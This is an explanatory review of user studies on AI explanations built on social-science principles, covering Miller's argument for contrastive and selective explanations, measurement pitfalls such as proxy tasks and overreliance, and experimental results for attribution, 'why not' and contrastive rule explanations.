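# User studies of AI explanations designed on social-science principles

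## What the social sciences say about explanation, and the AI methods this was meant to improve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It began with expert systems, programs that reasoned with hand-written rules and could display the rules they had used. Interest faded, then returned in the 2010s with machine learning systems that contain no readable rules. Most methods researchers built for these systems show how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

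Since the late 2010s, some researchers have argued that such reports look nothing like the explanations people give each other, and that AI systems would explain themselves better if they followed the human pattern. Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019) drew this argument from philosophy and psychology. The argument led designers to build new kinds of explanation and experimenters to test them on users.

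### Kinds of explanation

An attribution explanation scores or highlights how much each input feature (each item of information the system receives) contributed to a prediction. LIME and SHAP are two common ways to compute the scores. LIME alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP divides the output among the features according to the average difference each one makes when added to the others. For images, a saliency map colours the regions that contributed most to the prediction. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, call attribution the most popular way of explaining single predictions, though its record with users is mixed.

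An invented case shows how it differs from the alternatives. A bank's program can refuse a loan, offer a smaller one or grant it in full. It adds up points for each output and returns the one with the highest total. The points for one applicant are as follows.

| Input | Refuse | Smaller loan | Full loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts of £9,000 | +30 | +30 | −30 |
| Two missed payments in the past year | +25 | −10 | −20 |
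| Income of £24,000 | +15 | +15 | −5 |
| Four years in the same job | −10 | −10 | +15 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | −40 |

The program refuses the loan. An attribution explanation would give the applicant the "Refuse" column: debts +30, missed payments +25, income +15, job −10. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call this a unilateral explanation, which gives reasons for the AI's answer without comparing it with any other answer. The applicant correctly learns that the debts weighed most in the refusal, but cannot tell from this column that they counted equally toward the smaller loan.

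A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" and includes only the factors that made the difference. The outcome that occurred is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. If the applicant had expected the smaller loan, subtracting the second column from the first cancels the debts, the income and the job, and leaves 35 points for the missed payments. The explanation would be "The bank refused you, rather than offering a smaller loan, because you missed two payments in the past year." If the foil is the full loan, the subtraction gives 60 points for the debts, 45 for the missed payments, 20 for the income and −25 for the job, so the explanation would start with the debts. Both explanations are correct, and which one helps depends on what the applicant had expected.

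A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the system to give another output: "If your income had been £31,000, the bank would have offered you a smaller loan." The table does not contain this information, so someone has to run the program again on altered inputs to find it. The contrastive explanation with the same foil leaves out income because an income of £24,000 earns equal points for refusal and for the smaller loan, but a higher income could still change the result.

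A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes, and a counterfactual one compares the actual input with a changed input. Miller similarly distinguishes a foil, which is an alternative to the effect, from the counterfactuals that philosophers use to define causation, which suppose that the cause did not occur. Buçinca and colleagues note that researchers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and that the distinction blurs in tasks with only two possible outputs. In the loan example, if the smaller loan is not an option, the full loan is the only possible foil and the only other outcome a changed input can produce. "Why refuse rather than grant?" and "What would have turned the refusal into a grant?" then both concern the boundary between refusing and granting the full loan, and a fact that answers one question will usually answer the other. An experiment with a two-output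 task therefore cannot easily tell the two designs apart, whichever label the researchers use.

A selective explanation gives only the few causes that the explainer expects the recipient to find relevant, as in "The bank refused you mainly because of your debts and the missed payments." It doesn't have to compare the outcome with an alternative. Lai and colleagues draw on psychology for three criteria for selecting causes: relevance to the task, abnormality and changeability. If the bank selected causes by changeability, it would leave out income, because few applicants can raise it at will. If it used abnormality instead, it might mention only the missed payments, provided most applicants have none.

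The experiments use two simpler kinds of explanation as comparisons. A complete explanation lists all the relevant causes, or describes all of an agent's behaviour, without reference to a contrast. For the loan, it would go through all four rows. In these studies, a causal explanation names the feature or rule that produced the output and mentions no alternative: "The bank refused you because you have debts of £9,000."

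Systems that act call for goal-based explanations, which cite the agent's goals, beliefs and preferences. Suppose a hospital delivery robot passes the main lift and takes the service lift. An attribution explanation might report that the camera image of the lobby contributed most to the steering command. A goal-based explanation would be that the robot was trying to reach the laboratory by noon, believed the main lift was full, and prefers a detour to a wait.

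### The findings Miller drew on

Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and discussed a smaller number in detail. He complained that XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He also distinguished explanation from causal attribution. He argued that extracting and displaying the causes of an output is attribution, and that a lay user may be unable to use them. On that view, the "Refuse" column is only the raw material of an explanation. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) still draws on his survey for the claim that explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

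Much of the account of contrast comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose paper *Contrastive Explanation* gave Miller the terms fact and foil. Lipton's later essay *Making a Difference* starts from the observation that one cause can explain an event for one person and not for another. To explain a famine in India, a peasant may cite the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to stock food. Lipton argues that they have different questions in mind. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of food reserves explains why India had one when other countries did not.

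Lipton's rule is that an explanation of why E happened rather than F must cite a cause of E that has no counterpart in the case of F. He defends it against a looser rule from the philosopher David Lewis, who accepted any cause of E that would not have helped cause F if F had happened. Lewis used the example of his decision to go to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979, which he explained by Monash's invitation. Lipton objects that the invitation would pass Lewis's test even if Oxford had also invited him, when it would not explain the choice. Under Lipton's rule, the invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him. The subtraction in the loan table works the same way, since anything that counts equally for both outcomes cancels out.

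Lipton also explains why a foil is useful. If a car is belching black smoke, a full account of the causes may be little help to the owner, because many of them also make the engine run. Asking why the car smokes rather than runs normally directs attention to the fault. Lipton left some problems open, including what to cite when fact and foil differ in several ways that have opposing effects. He thought a single causal difference was rare in real life. The same difficulty must arise all the time with AI models that have hundreds of inputs, and it already arises in the full-loan contrast above.

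The psychologist Denis Hilton reached a similar position from studies of how people assign causes. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) argues that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another, and that whatever the two cases share is treated as background. For example, the United States could not have dropped the atomic bomb on Japan as an act of war if the two countries had been at peace. But they would also have been at war if the Americans had relied on conventional weapons, so the war does not explain the choice of weapon.

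Miller reports the view of the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber that some why-questions, typically those people ask out of curiosity, have no foil and call for an unbroken causal chain. When there is a foil, the asker often leaves it unspoken. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the asker expected her to leave it shut, but doesn't help if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning. People are good at guessing which foil is meant, but an AI system has to ask or find some other way to infer it.

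Miller illustrates how people select causes with a story that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote about a fatal car crash. The story is a few paragraphs long, but Hilton's diagram of it contains over 20 events and 30 causes, of which people cite one or two. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to complete an "if only" sentence on behalf of the victim's family. Participants who had read that the victim took an unusual route home tended to imagine a different route, while those who had read that he left work early more often imagined a different departure time. People tend to choose abnormal events and intentional acts as explanations. Other studies found that people prefer explanations with few causes. When Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall described a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, participants preferred pregnancy as the explanation over three separate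 causes. When Tania Lombrozo later supplied figures that made a combination of diseases more likely than a single disease, the preference for one cause weakened but did not disappear.

Miller adds that statistics alone are rarely a satisfying explanation. A student who asks why she scored 50% on an exam gains little from hearing that most of the class scored about the same.

For human action, Miller relies on the psychologist Bertram Malle. In Malle's account, people explain unintentional behaviour by causes and intentional behaviour mostly by reasons, which are the beliefs, desires and values the person acted on. People also explain intentional acts by factors in the background of those reasons, such as personality or culture, and by factors that enabled the action to succeed. Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference between a reason and a background factor with Jessie, who punishes her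 son. "He broke the window" could be Jessie's own reason, but "She is a tyrant" is a background factor because, even if it is true and led to the punishment, she would never have reasoned from it. Miller applies the scheme to planning software. If a planner picks a route because it has the lowest cost, Miller treats the drive to minimise cost as a background factor, similar to a personality trait. This is close to explaining the choice by the planner's goals, since Malle counts what an agent values among its reasons.

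Hilton also treated explanation as conversation. The explainer first works out the cause and then presents it to somebody, following the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative talk: be truthful, relevant and clear, and be as informative as necessary but no more. Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, a boy facing an assault charge after a school fight. Some participants believed that their listener already knew about George's character, and others believed that the listener knew the circumstances of the fight. In their explanations, both groups cited what they thought the listener did not know. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, have since built a formal theory of causal explanation on similar conversational principles.

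### The argument that the experiments test

Miller reviewed how people explain things to each other. The conclusion that AI systems should do likewise, because users will then understand more and decide better, needs four premises:

1. People explain to each other in these ways.
2. Explanations of this form are easier to process than attribution scores or complete explanations.
3. Easier processing gives better understanding and better decisions.
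4. What holds between people holds between a person and an AI system.

Miller's evidence is mainly about how people explain (premise 1). In most of the studies he describes, participants gave, chose or rated explanations. Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon, for instance, had some participants describe robots and others explain why the robots belonged to a category. Those who explained concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories. Such studies are strong evidence of what people look for when they explain, but a preference for a form of explanation doesn't show how much anyone learns from it.

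The claim that such explanations are easier to process is partly an inference. Miller writes that complete explanations are too great a burden and that people seem "cognitively wired" for contrast, so lay users should find contrastive explanations more intuitive. He considers the objection that AI models have short causal chains that a diagram could show at a glance, and answers that length is only part of the problem. His most direct evidence that surplus information does harm comes from Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger. They told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme. The effect disappeared in a later study in which participants learned that the facts had been selected at random, which suggests that people ordinarily assume what they are told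 is relevant. An applicant reading a long list of scores might make the same assumption, although the participants in these studies were judging a student and were not given an explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues hypothesize that users learn more from contrastive explanations because these address the gap in the user's knowledge and are shorter and easier to parse. Lai and colleagues describe another way that easier explanations could help. People weigh the effort of studying an explanation against simply deferring to the AI, so reducing that effort could make them more willing to check the AI.

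Miller's own material gives reasons for doubt. Lombrozo's participants still favoured the simple explanation when it was less likely. Joseph Williams and colleagues found that people who explained categories to themselves while learning them did better on typical items but worse on exceptions, because they overgeneralised. A short explanation also leaves things out by design. The applicant who asks about the smaller loan isn't told about the £9,000 of debts, so would struggle to predict the program's decision on somebody else's application.

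To support applying findings about how people explain each other's behaviour to machines, Miller cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a film of moving triangles and a circle. The participants described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Following Maartje de Graaf and Malle, Miller expects users to want AI behaviour explained in the same terms. The experiment shows how readily people apply these terms to objects, but the terms may still be inaccurate for a given machine, such as a program that scores loan applications, which has no beliefs or desires.

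Lai and colleagues raise a more serious problem. Explanations in AI-assisted decisions should help the user notice when the AI is wrong, but people seldom explain themselves to expose their own mistakes. Miller himself observed that a convincing explanation may win more trust than one that is more likely to be true. An AI that explained itself as people do could therefore become more persuasive without making its errors easier to catch.

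The user's purpose also matters. Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* that explanation techniques answer structurally different questions, and that we can't assume users know which technique fits their question. If they are right, attribution, contrastive and counterfactual explanations each suit some questions better than others, and an experiment that gives all participants the same task will favour whichever design suits that task.

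## How to tell whether one explanation works better than another

Few papers on explainable AI include an experiment with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user interview" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a test on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers whose abstracts described user tests in other words. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found user studies in 11%. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

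The user tests also vary in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not state how many people took part, and Suh and colleagues found that many asked participants little more than whether they thought the system was explainable.

### Outcomes and test items

Suppose a bank's program advises a loan officer to grant or refuse each loan, and the officer has to judge whether the applicant would repay. Researchers could test the program's explanations in several ways.

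| Outcome | Example test item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding | "The program recommended refusal. Which change would most likely reverse that: lower debts, a higher income or a different job?" | Share of answers that match how the program works |
| Prediction test | "Here is a new applicant. Will the program recommend granting or refusing the loan?" | Share of answers that match the program's output, even where the program is wrong |
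| Decision accuracy | "The program recommends refusal. Would this applicant repay?" | Share of the officer's final decisions that are correct |
| Overreliance | The same item, in cases where the program's advice is wrong | Share of those cases in which the officer follows the advice |
| Learning | "Here is a new applicant. Would this applicant repay?", with the program switched off | Share of correct answers, compared with officers who trained without explanations |
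| Satisfaction, trust and perceived understanding | "I am satisfied with this explanation", "I trust this program", "I understand how the program made this recommendation" | Average rating, for instance from 1 to 5 |

Some prediction tests use an altered case instead of a new one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed participants a film review that a model had classed as positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Participants then saw a version with a few words changed and had to predict whether the model would still class it as positive, which it did.

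A prediction test and a decision task can have opposite right answers. If the program is about to refuse a loan to somebody who would have repaid it, "refuse" is the right prediction, but granting the loan is the right decision. For a loan officer, learning can also mean getting better at judging applicants, which researchers can test by switching the program off, or getting better at predicting the program, which they can test by removing only the explanations.

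Some experiments report how often users agree with the AI, but more agreement does not necessarily mean that an explanation works better. In the invented results below, the AI is right for 80 of 100 applicants and wrong for the other 20.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer follows correct advice | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Officer follows wrong advice | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
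| Agreement with the program | 72% | 84% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |
| Decision accuracy | 76% | 76% |

The explanation raised officers' agreement with the advice by 12 points but did not change decision accuracy, because they followed correct advice in six more cases and wrong advice in another six.

The outcome depends on how often the program is wrong. If it is right in a share *p* of cases, then

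change in accuracy = *p* × (rise in following correct advice) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in following wrong advice).

In the table, the change in accuracy is 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 30, which is zero. If the officers behaved the same way with a program that was right 95% of the time, the explanation would raise their accuracy by almost 6 points. If half the advice were wrong, the explanation would lower their accuracy by about 11 points. Researchers often include extra AI errors so that they have enough to study, and this alone can make a persuasive explanation look harmful when it would look useful with very few errors.

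### When cheap measures mislead

Prediction tests and ratings are easier to run than realistic decision tasks, so researchers often use them as substitutes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked whether the substitutes lead to the same conclusions. They showed participants 24 photographs of meals, with the output of a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised, and each participant saw both kinds.

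In one experiment, 183 people had to predict an AI's judgment of a plate's fat content. They were correct 64% of the time whether the AI showed similar plates or listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In another experiment, people had to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. Here 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and participants gave it higher trust ratings. But they also over-relied on it more. When the AI was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 52% of the time with the ingredients and 37% of the time with the similar plates.

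The prediction test alone would have shown no difference in performance, and choosing by ratings alone in the decision task would have meant picking the explanation that led to more overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. They suspect that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. The experiments covered one topic and two kinds of explanation, so they show that the measures can lead to different conclusions, but not how often.

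### What each comparison group can establish

The same decision task shows why the comparison group matters. Participants without any AI were right 46% of the time, those with advice alone 68%, and those with advice and explanations 74%. The explanations therefore appear to add 6 points, rather than the 28 that a comparison with the no-AI group would suggest. Even the 6 points are uncertain, because only 19 people received advice alone and the statistical test treated each person's 24 answers as if they came from 24 different people.

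Comparison with a group without AI can therefore show only whether the AI and its explanation help when combined, and most such combinations do. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found across 1,955 comparisons that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Many of these tasks would have been better left entirely to the person or entirely to the AI.

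To measure an explanation's effect, researchers need a comparison group that receives the AI's advice without the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's behavioural value as the difference in users' accuracy with and without it. By this measure, all three explanations in an earlier experiment on detecting deceptive text reliably improved decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a variant in which each participant sees the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but the extra stage also gives participants more time to think. In a prediction test, the comparison group sees examples of the system's behaviour without explanations.

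To show that a social-science design improves on attribution, a study needs a group that sees attribution explanations. Ideally, another group gets the AI's advice with no explanation, because otherwise the new design might do better only because attribution made people's decisions worse. To show that people benefit when an explanation leaves things out, a study needs to compare it with a complete explanation. Comparing two social-science designs, such as contrastive and counterfactual explanations, can show which works better, but not whether either improves on attribution or on no explanation.

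### Differences that can distort the comparison

A contrastive explanation is usually shorter than a complete one and contains less information. If users do better with it, the contrast may have helped them, or they may have had less to read. Comparing it with an attribution explanation of the same length would help separate these possibilities. If the test covers causes that the contrastive explanation omits, the group with the complete explanation has an advantage unrelated to how easy either explanation is to understand.

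Explanations can also differ in format and tone. Attribution scores usually come as a chart, while a contrastive or goal-based explanation is often a sentence, so an experiment may be comparing charts with sentences. Tone can matter too. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. The effect appeared to taper off with the most persuasive wording.

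The foil, which is the alternative that an explanation contrasts with the AI's output, can give away the answer. Suppose the AI has ten possible outputs and the researchers always use the correct one as the foil when the AI is wrong. The user then has only two options to consider, one of which is correct. To find out whether the contrast itself helps, the researchers would have to show the same alternative to the other groups.

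Explanations can give away the answer when a test asks people to predict what a model will do. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME's output includes a predicted probability, so a participant who sees it next to the test case hardly needs to understand the model. They therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another.

In earlier experiments comparing interactive explanations with static ones, people with the interactive version could often find out more about the model. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can control the amount of information. The 64 students in the study had 30 minutes to work out how a model classified ten cases, and all of them could generate as many sets of counterfactual explanations as they liked. One version of the interface kept the generation settings fixed, another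 varied them at random, and a third let the students adjust them with sliders.

The inputs had letters instead of names, so that students could not rely on what they already knew about loans or wine. Afterwards the students had to say which inputs affected the output, predict the output for new cases, and choose the change most likely to reverse that output. Average scores were 7.7 out of 10 with both fixed and random settings and 7.4 with sliders, but the difference was not significant. Students' ratings of their own understanding did differ, from 4.3 out of 7 with fixed settings to 3.1 with sliders.

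All students had access to equivalent information, so a gain in the slider group could not have come from information unavailable to the others. But the control was imperfect, because students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings. With about 21 students in each group and high scores throughout, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

### How well attribution explanations work

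Two experiments from 2020 suggested that feature attribution often helped users little, which would make it easier for new designs to beat. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other, which was less accurate for New York, on Los Angeles listings. Participants saw bar charts of the features that most influenced each model's predictions, except for a control group, which saw random bars.

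On data with 19 features, people who saw SHAP scores chose correctly 52.6% of the time, against 49.5% for those who saw random bars. With eight more features, the figures were 69.5% and 60.2%. Random bars contain no information about the models, so Dinu and colleagues suggest that people reached 60.2% by choosing the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples. Without the random bars for comparison, SHAP would have seemed to beat guessing by almost 20 points. Bars from a simple regression model did worse than random ones on the larger data set, at 46.7%.

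In their forward test, Hase and Bansal had students study 16 examples of a model's outputs and predict its outputs for new cases. The students then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The model got half of the test cases wrong, so students could not succeed by working out the true answer. Across this test and the one with altered cases, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points from a baseline of about 71% when the model used a table of personal details to predict income, and by 1 point on film reviews. A method that showed the steps from the original input to a counterfactual one raised accuracy by 5 points on the table and lowered it by 2 on the reviews, but neither change was statistically significant.

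Only 32 students took part, some of them twice, and the margins of error were around 9 points or more, so the study may have missed useful effects. The forward test had no group that studied the examples a second time without explanations, so some of any improvement could come from the extra study. Most methods produced so little improvement, though, that this effect was probably small. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly.

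Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people reason with attributions. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's outputs, then ran an online experiment with 335 people. Participants in the experiment trained with attribution bars that pointed towards one of two outputs, with importance scores that had a size but no direction, or with no explanation. They then took prediction tests with and without the explanation on screen. Each participant worked with one of three data sets, and each case had five features. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

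| Explanation in training | On screen during the test | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Yes | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Attribution | No | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Importance scores | Yes | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Importance scores | No | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| None | No | 68% | 58% | 61% |

Attribution did very well while the bars were on screen. But the students who thought aloud had all added up the bars on each side and chosen the output with the larger total. This requires reading a chart correctly, but not knowing why high alcohol counts towards one type of wine. When the bars disappeared, accuracy on the forest data fell from 95% to 57%, about the same as for people who had never seen an explanation.

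Rawshan and colleagues report that people who trained with explanations kept an advantage when they no longer had them. Their tests for each data set give this limited support, since the only significant advantage over the group without explanations was for importance scores on the wine data. They also used a computer model of the participants' reasoning to estimate that 32% to 65% of the people who had trained with attribution still tried to add up contributions from memory, while the others fell back on a few features that seemed important.

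Given these results, a social-science design has little room to beat attribution on a prediction test while the explanation is on screen, particularly on the forest data, but much more room once the explanation is gone. Attribution also already contains a kind of contrast when a task has only two outputs, because a bar that points towards one output points away from the other. Rawshan and colleagues think this is why people reasoned more consistently with the bars than with importance scores.

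The most recent pooled evidence on how explanations affect decisions comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on tasks in which users choose between set answers. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people without AI by 0.52 standard deviations, and better than people given the advice alone by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). An effect of 0.09 would move an average user from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

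The true effect may be even smaller. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. When Haag excluded the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

Attribution alone had an effect of 0.11 on decision accuracy, so it sets a low standard for other explanations to beat. Counterfactual explanations had an effect of −0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately better or worse than advice alone. The differences between types of explanation were not significant. Haag left out prediction tests, as well as learning experiments in which users saw explanations only after making a decision. Haag also grouped explanations that answer "why not?" with attribution, so the analysis cannot show whether contrastive explanations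 do better.

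## Contrastive explanations and users' understanding of the system

A contrastive explanation covers a single case, but understanding the system also requires knowing what it will do in other cases. Most experiments on whether contrast helps with this have compared explanations of why the system did not produce some other output ("why not") with explanations of why it produced the output it did ("why"). Buçinca and colleagues found that contrastive explanations could improve users' own skill at the task, which is a separate outcome from understanding the system.

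### "Why" against "why not"

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) tested explanations of programs that act on what their sensors detect about the user's situation. More than 200 people saw examples of such a system at work, together with explanations, and then took a test of how it worked. Those who had read why the system acted as it did understood it better than those who had read why it did not act differently. The experiment was published eight years before Miller argued for contrastive explanations in his review.

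The result makes sense for a system that follows rules. Suppose a wristband logs exercise whenever the wearer's pulse is above 110 and their pace is above 6 km/h. The explanation "It logged exercise because your pulse was above 110 and your pace was above 6 km/h" gives the whole rule. Now suppose someone with a slow pulse walks fast and asks why the wristband did not log exercise. The correct contrastive answer is that their pulse was below 110. It leaves out pace because pace did not separate the two outcomes. They need at least one more case to learn the rest of the rule, so they start at a disadvantage on a test about the whole system.

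Two later experiments suggest the opposite. The larger, *Let Me Explain What I Did or What I Would Have Done* (2024), had 762 participants. One group received no explanation. The others received either a contrastive "why not" explanation or a comparative "why" explanation, in either self-referring or neutral wording. Both kinds of explanation improved understanding, but contrastive ones led to significantly higher factual understanding. The self-referring wording made no difference to understanding or trust.

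Participants also found the contrastive explanations more complex, which fits poorly with the theory that contrast helps by making explanations easier to process. They learned more from the explanations they found harder, perhaps because they had to study them more closely. The "why" explanations were also comparative, so the experiment does not show the effect of adding a contrast to an explanation that makes no comparison.

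In the other experiment, reported in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) showed 24 traffic scenarios as sequences of drawings to 101 people in the United Kingdom. Captions explained what the self-driving car did in each scenario, and each participant saw only one kind of caption. "What" captions were meant to state the car's action without a reason, and "what if" captions gave the outcome of a possible action.

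Participants then answered 30 multiple-choice questions about scenes without captions. Ten questions asked who had or had not broken the road rules, which Omeiza calls accountability. Another ten asked what the car would do next, and the last ten asked which of four statements best fitted the scene. Guessing would give an average score of 7.5. Participants also rated their agreement with seven favourable statements about the explanations, such as that they were detailed enough.

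| Caption | Participants | Mean quiz score (out of 30) | Mean rating of the explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |

The "why not" group scored significantly higher on the whole quiz than the "what" and "what if" groups. It also beat the "why" group by 2.4 points, about two thirds of a standard deviation, but this was not significant with so few people. On the separate sets of questions, the "why not" group significantly outscored all three other groups on accountability and on predicting the car's next action, although the margin on prediction was narrow. The "why" group had the highest average on choosing the statement that fitted the scene.

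However, people rated the "why" captions significantly higher than the "why not" captions, so an experimenter who had collected only ratings would have chosen "why". An individual's rating had no significant correlation with their quiz score.

However, the captions differed in more than the contrast. In one scenario, a vehicle pulls out of a side road and the self-driving car has to stop. The "what" caption was that the car had stopped to avoid a collision. The "why not" caption was that it could not continue because a vehicle had unexpectedly blocked its path, followed by the rule that side-road traffic must yield to main-road traffic. Under Omeiza's template for near misses, "why not" captions had to state the road rule emphatically, whereas "why" captions had to name the offence. For collisions, "why not" captions also had to explain why the car was in the right and why it had not reacted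 in time.

Participants who read "why not" captions had seen the rules stated before they had to say who had broken them. Some of the rules were new to all participants, because Omeiza had the traffic keep to the right, unlike in the United Kingdom, and invented some of the road signs. Some of the advantage on accountability could therefore have come from reading the rules, with or without a contrast in the caption.

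Scenarios with emergency vehicles allow a cleaner comparison because the templates for "why" and "why not" captions called for the same two elements, the circumstances and a justification. The only planned difference was whether the caption explained what the car did or what it did not do. The "why not" group scored significantly higher than the "why" group on the emergency questions (p < 0.001). This is the best evidence in the experiment that contrast itself helped, although Omeiza wrote the captions by hand and they may have differed in other ways. The reported differences between the two groups in collisions were not significant. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues conclude in *Towards Accountability*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that the type of explanation matters mostly in emergencies and collisions.

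The quiz tested understanding rather than asking for ratings, but much of it tested knowledge of traffic rules. The car's actions and the captions did not come from real driving software. A participant could do well by learning which vehicle had the right of way. That knowledge is useful for judging an accident but reveals little about how a trained driving model reaches its decisions.

### Contrastive rules and contrastive examples

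Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested understanding, persuasion and decisions in the same setting. Participants without diabetes imagined that they had it and decided, with advice from a fictitious system, whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Each situation gave the values of three factors from a list of nine. Mood, water and caffeine had no effect on the dose, and the other six followed the rules below. In the second of two experiments, the system used some wrong thresholds.

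| Factor | Effect on dose | Correct threshold | Threshold in the faulty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | Lower | More than 1 unit | Same |
| Planned exercise | Lower | More than 17 minutes | More than 20 minutes |
| Physical health | Lower | Diarrhoea and nausea | Same |
| Sleep | Higher | Less than 6 hours | Same |
| Temperature | Higher | Above 26 °C | Above 31 °C |
| Expected tension | Higher | Above 3 on a scale | Above 4 on a scale |

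One group received contrastive rules, another received contrastive examples, and a control group received only the advice. In the paper's illustration, the system advises a lower dose at 8 °C. The rule-based explanation is that the system advises a lower dose below 10 °C and would have advised a normal dose above 30 °C. The example-based explanation describes a past day at 7 °C, when a lower dose proved correct, and another at 31 °C, when a normal dose did. Van der Waa and colleagues expected people to learn more from the rules, because rules state the boundary between the two pieces of advice, and to find the examples more persuasive, because examples show the system being right.

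In the first experiment, 45 people worked through 18 situations with the system's advice and any explanation on screen. They then predicted the advice for 30 new situations without seeing either, and chose the factor that had decided it in each case.

People who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the deciding factor than the control group or people who had seen examples. The effect was large, with the type of explanation accounting for about 41% of the variation in scores. People who had seen examples did no better than the control group. The control group was already right almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, probably because it is easy to guess that alcohol or illness matters.

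Neither style significantly improved predictions of the advice. A rule-based explanation names the deciding factor, so participants could answer the question about factors from what they had just read. To predict the advice for a new situation, they also had to remember whether each factor raised or lowered the dose, and at what threshold. If the practice situations were spread evenly over the six rules, they saw each rule about three times. Participants said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule existed. Rawshan and colleagues saw something similar with attribution, where most of the benefit on the forest data disappeared once participants could no longer see the bars.

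The null result on prediction is weak evidence that contrastive explanations don't help. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain.

Participants also rated their own understanding of the system. Those who had seen rules gave significantly higher ratings than the control group, but the ratings did not correlate significantly with performance. The correlation was −0.01 with correctly predicting the system's advice and 0.19 with naming the right factor.

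For the second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues recruited another 45 people and used the faulty system, which was right two thirds of the time. At 28 °C, for example, the correct rule for heat called for a higher dose, but the system's rule applied only above 31 °C. After each of 18 practice decisions, participants learned whether they had been correct, so they could find out where the system went wrong. They then made 30 decisions with the advice and any explanation in view.

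Both explanation groups followed the advice significantly more often than the control group. The evidence is strong for examples (p < 0.001) but fragile for rules (p = 0.049). Van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in the rule group who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and they note that this affected the outcome. Examples were not significantly more persuasive than rules.

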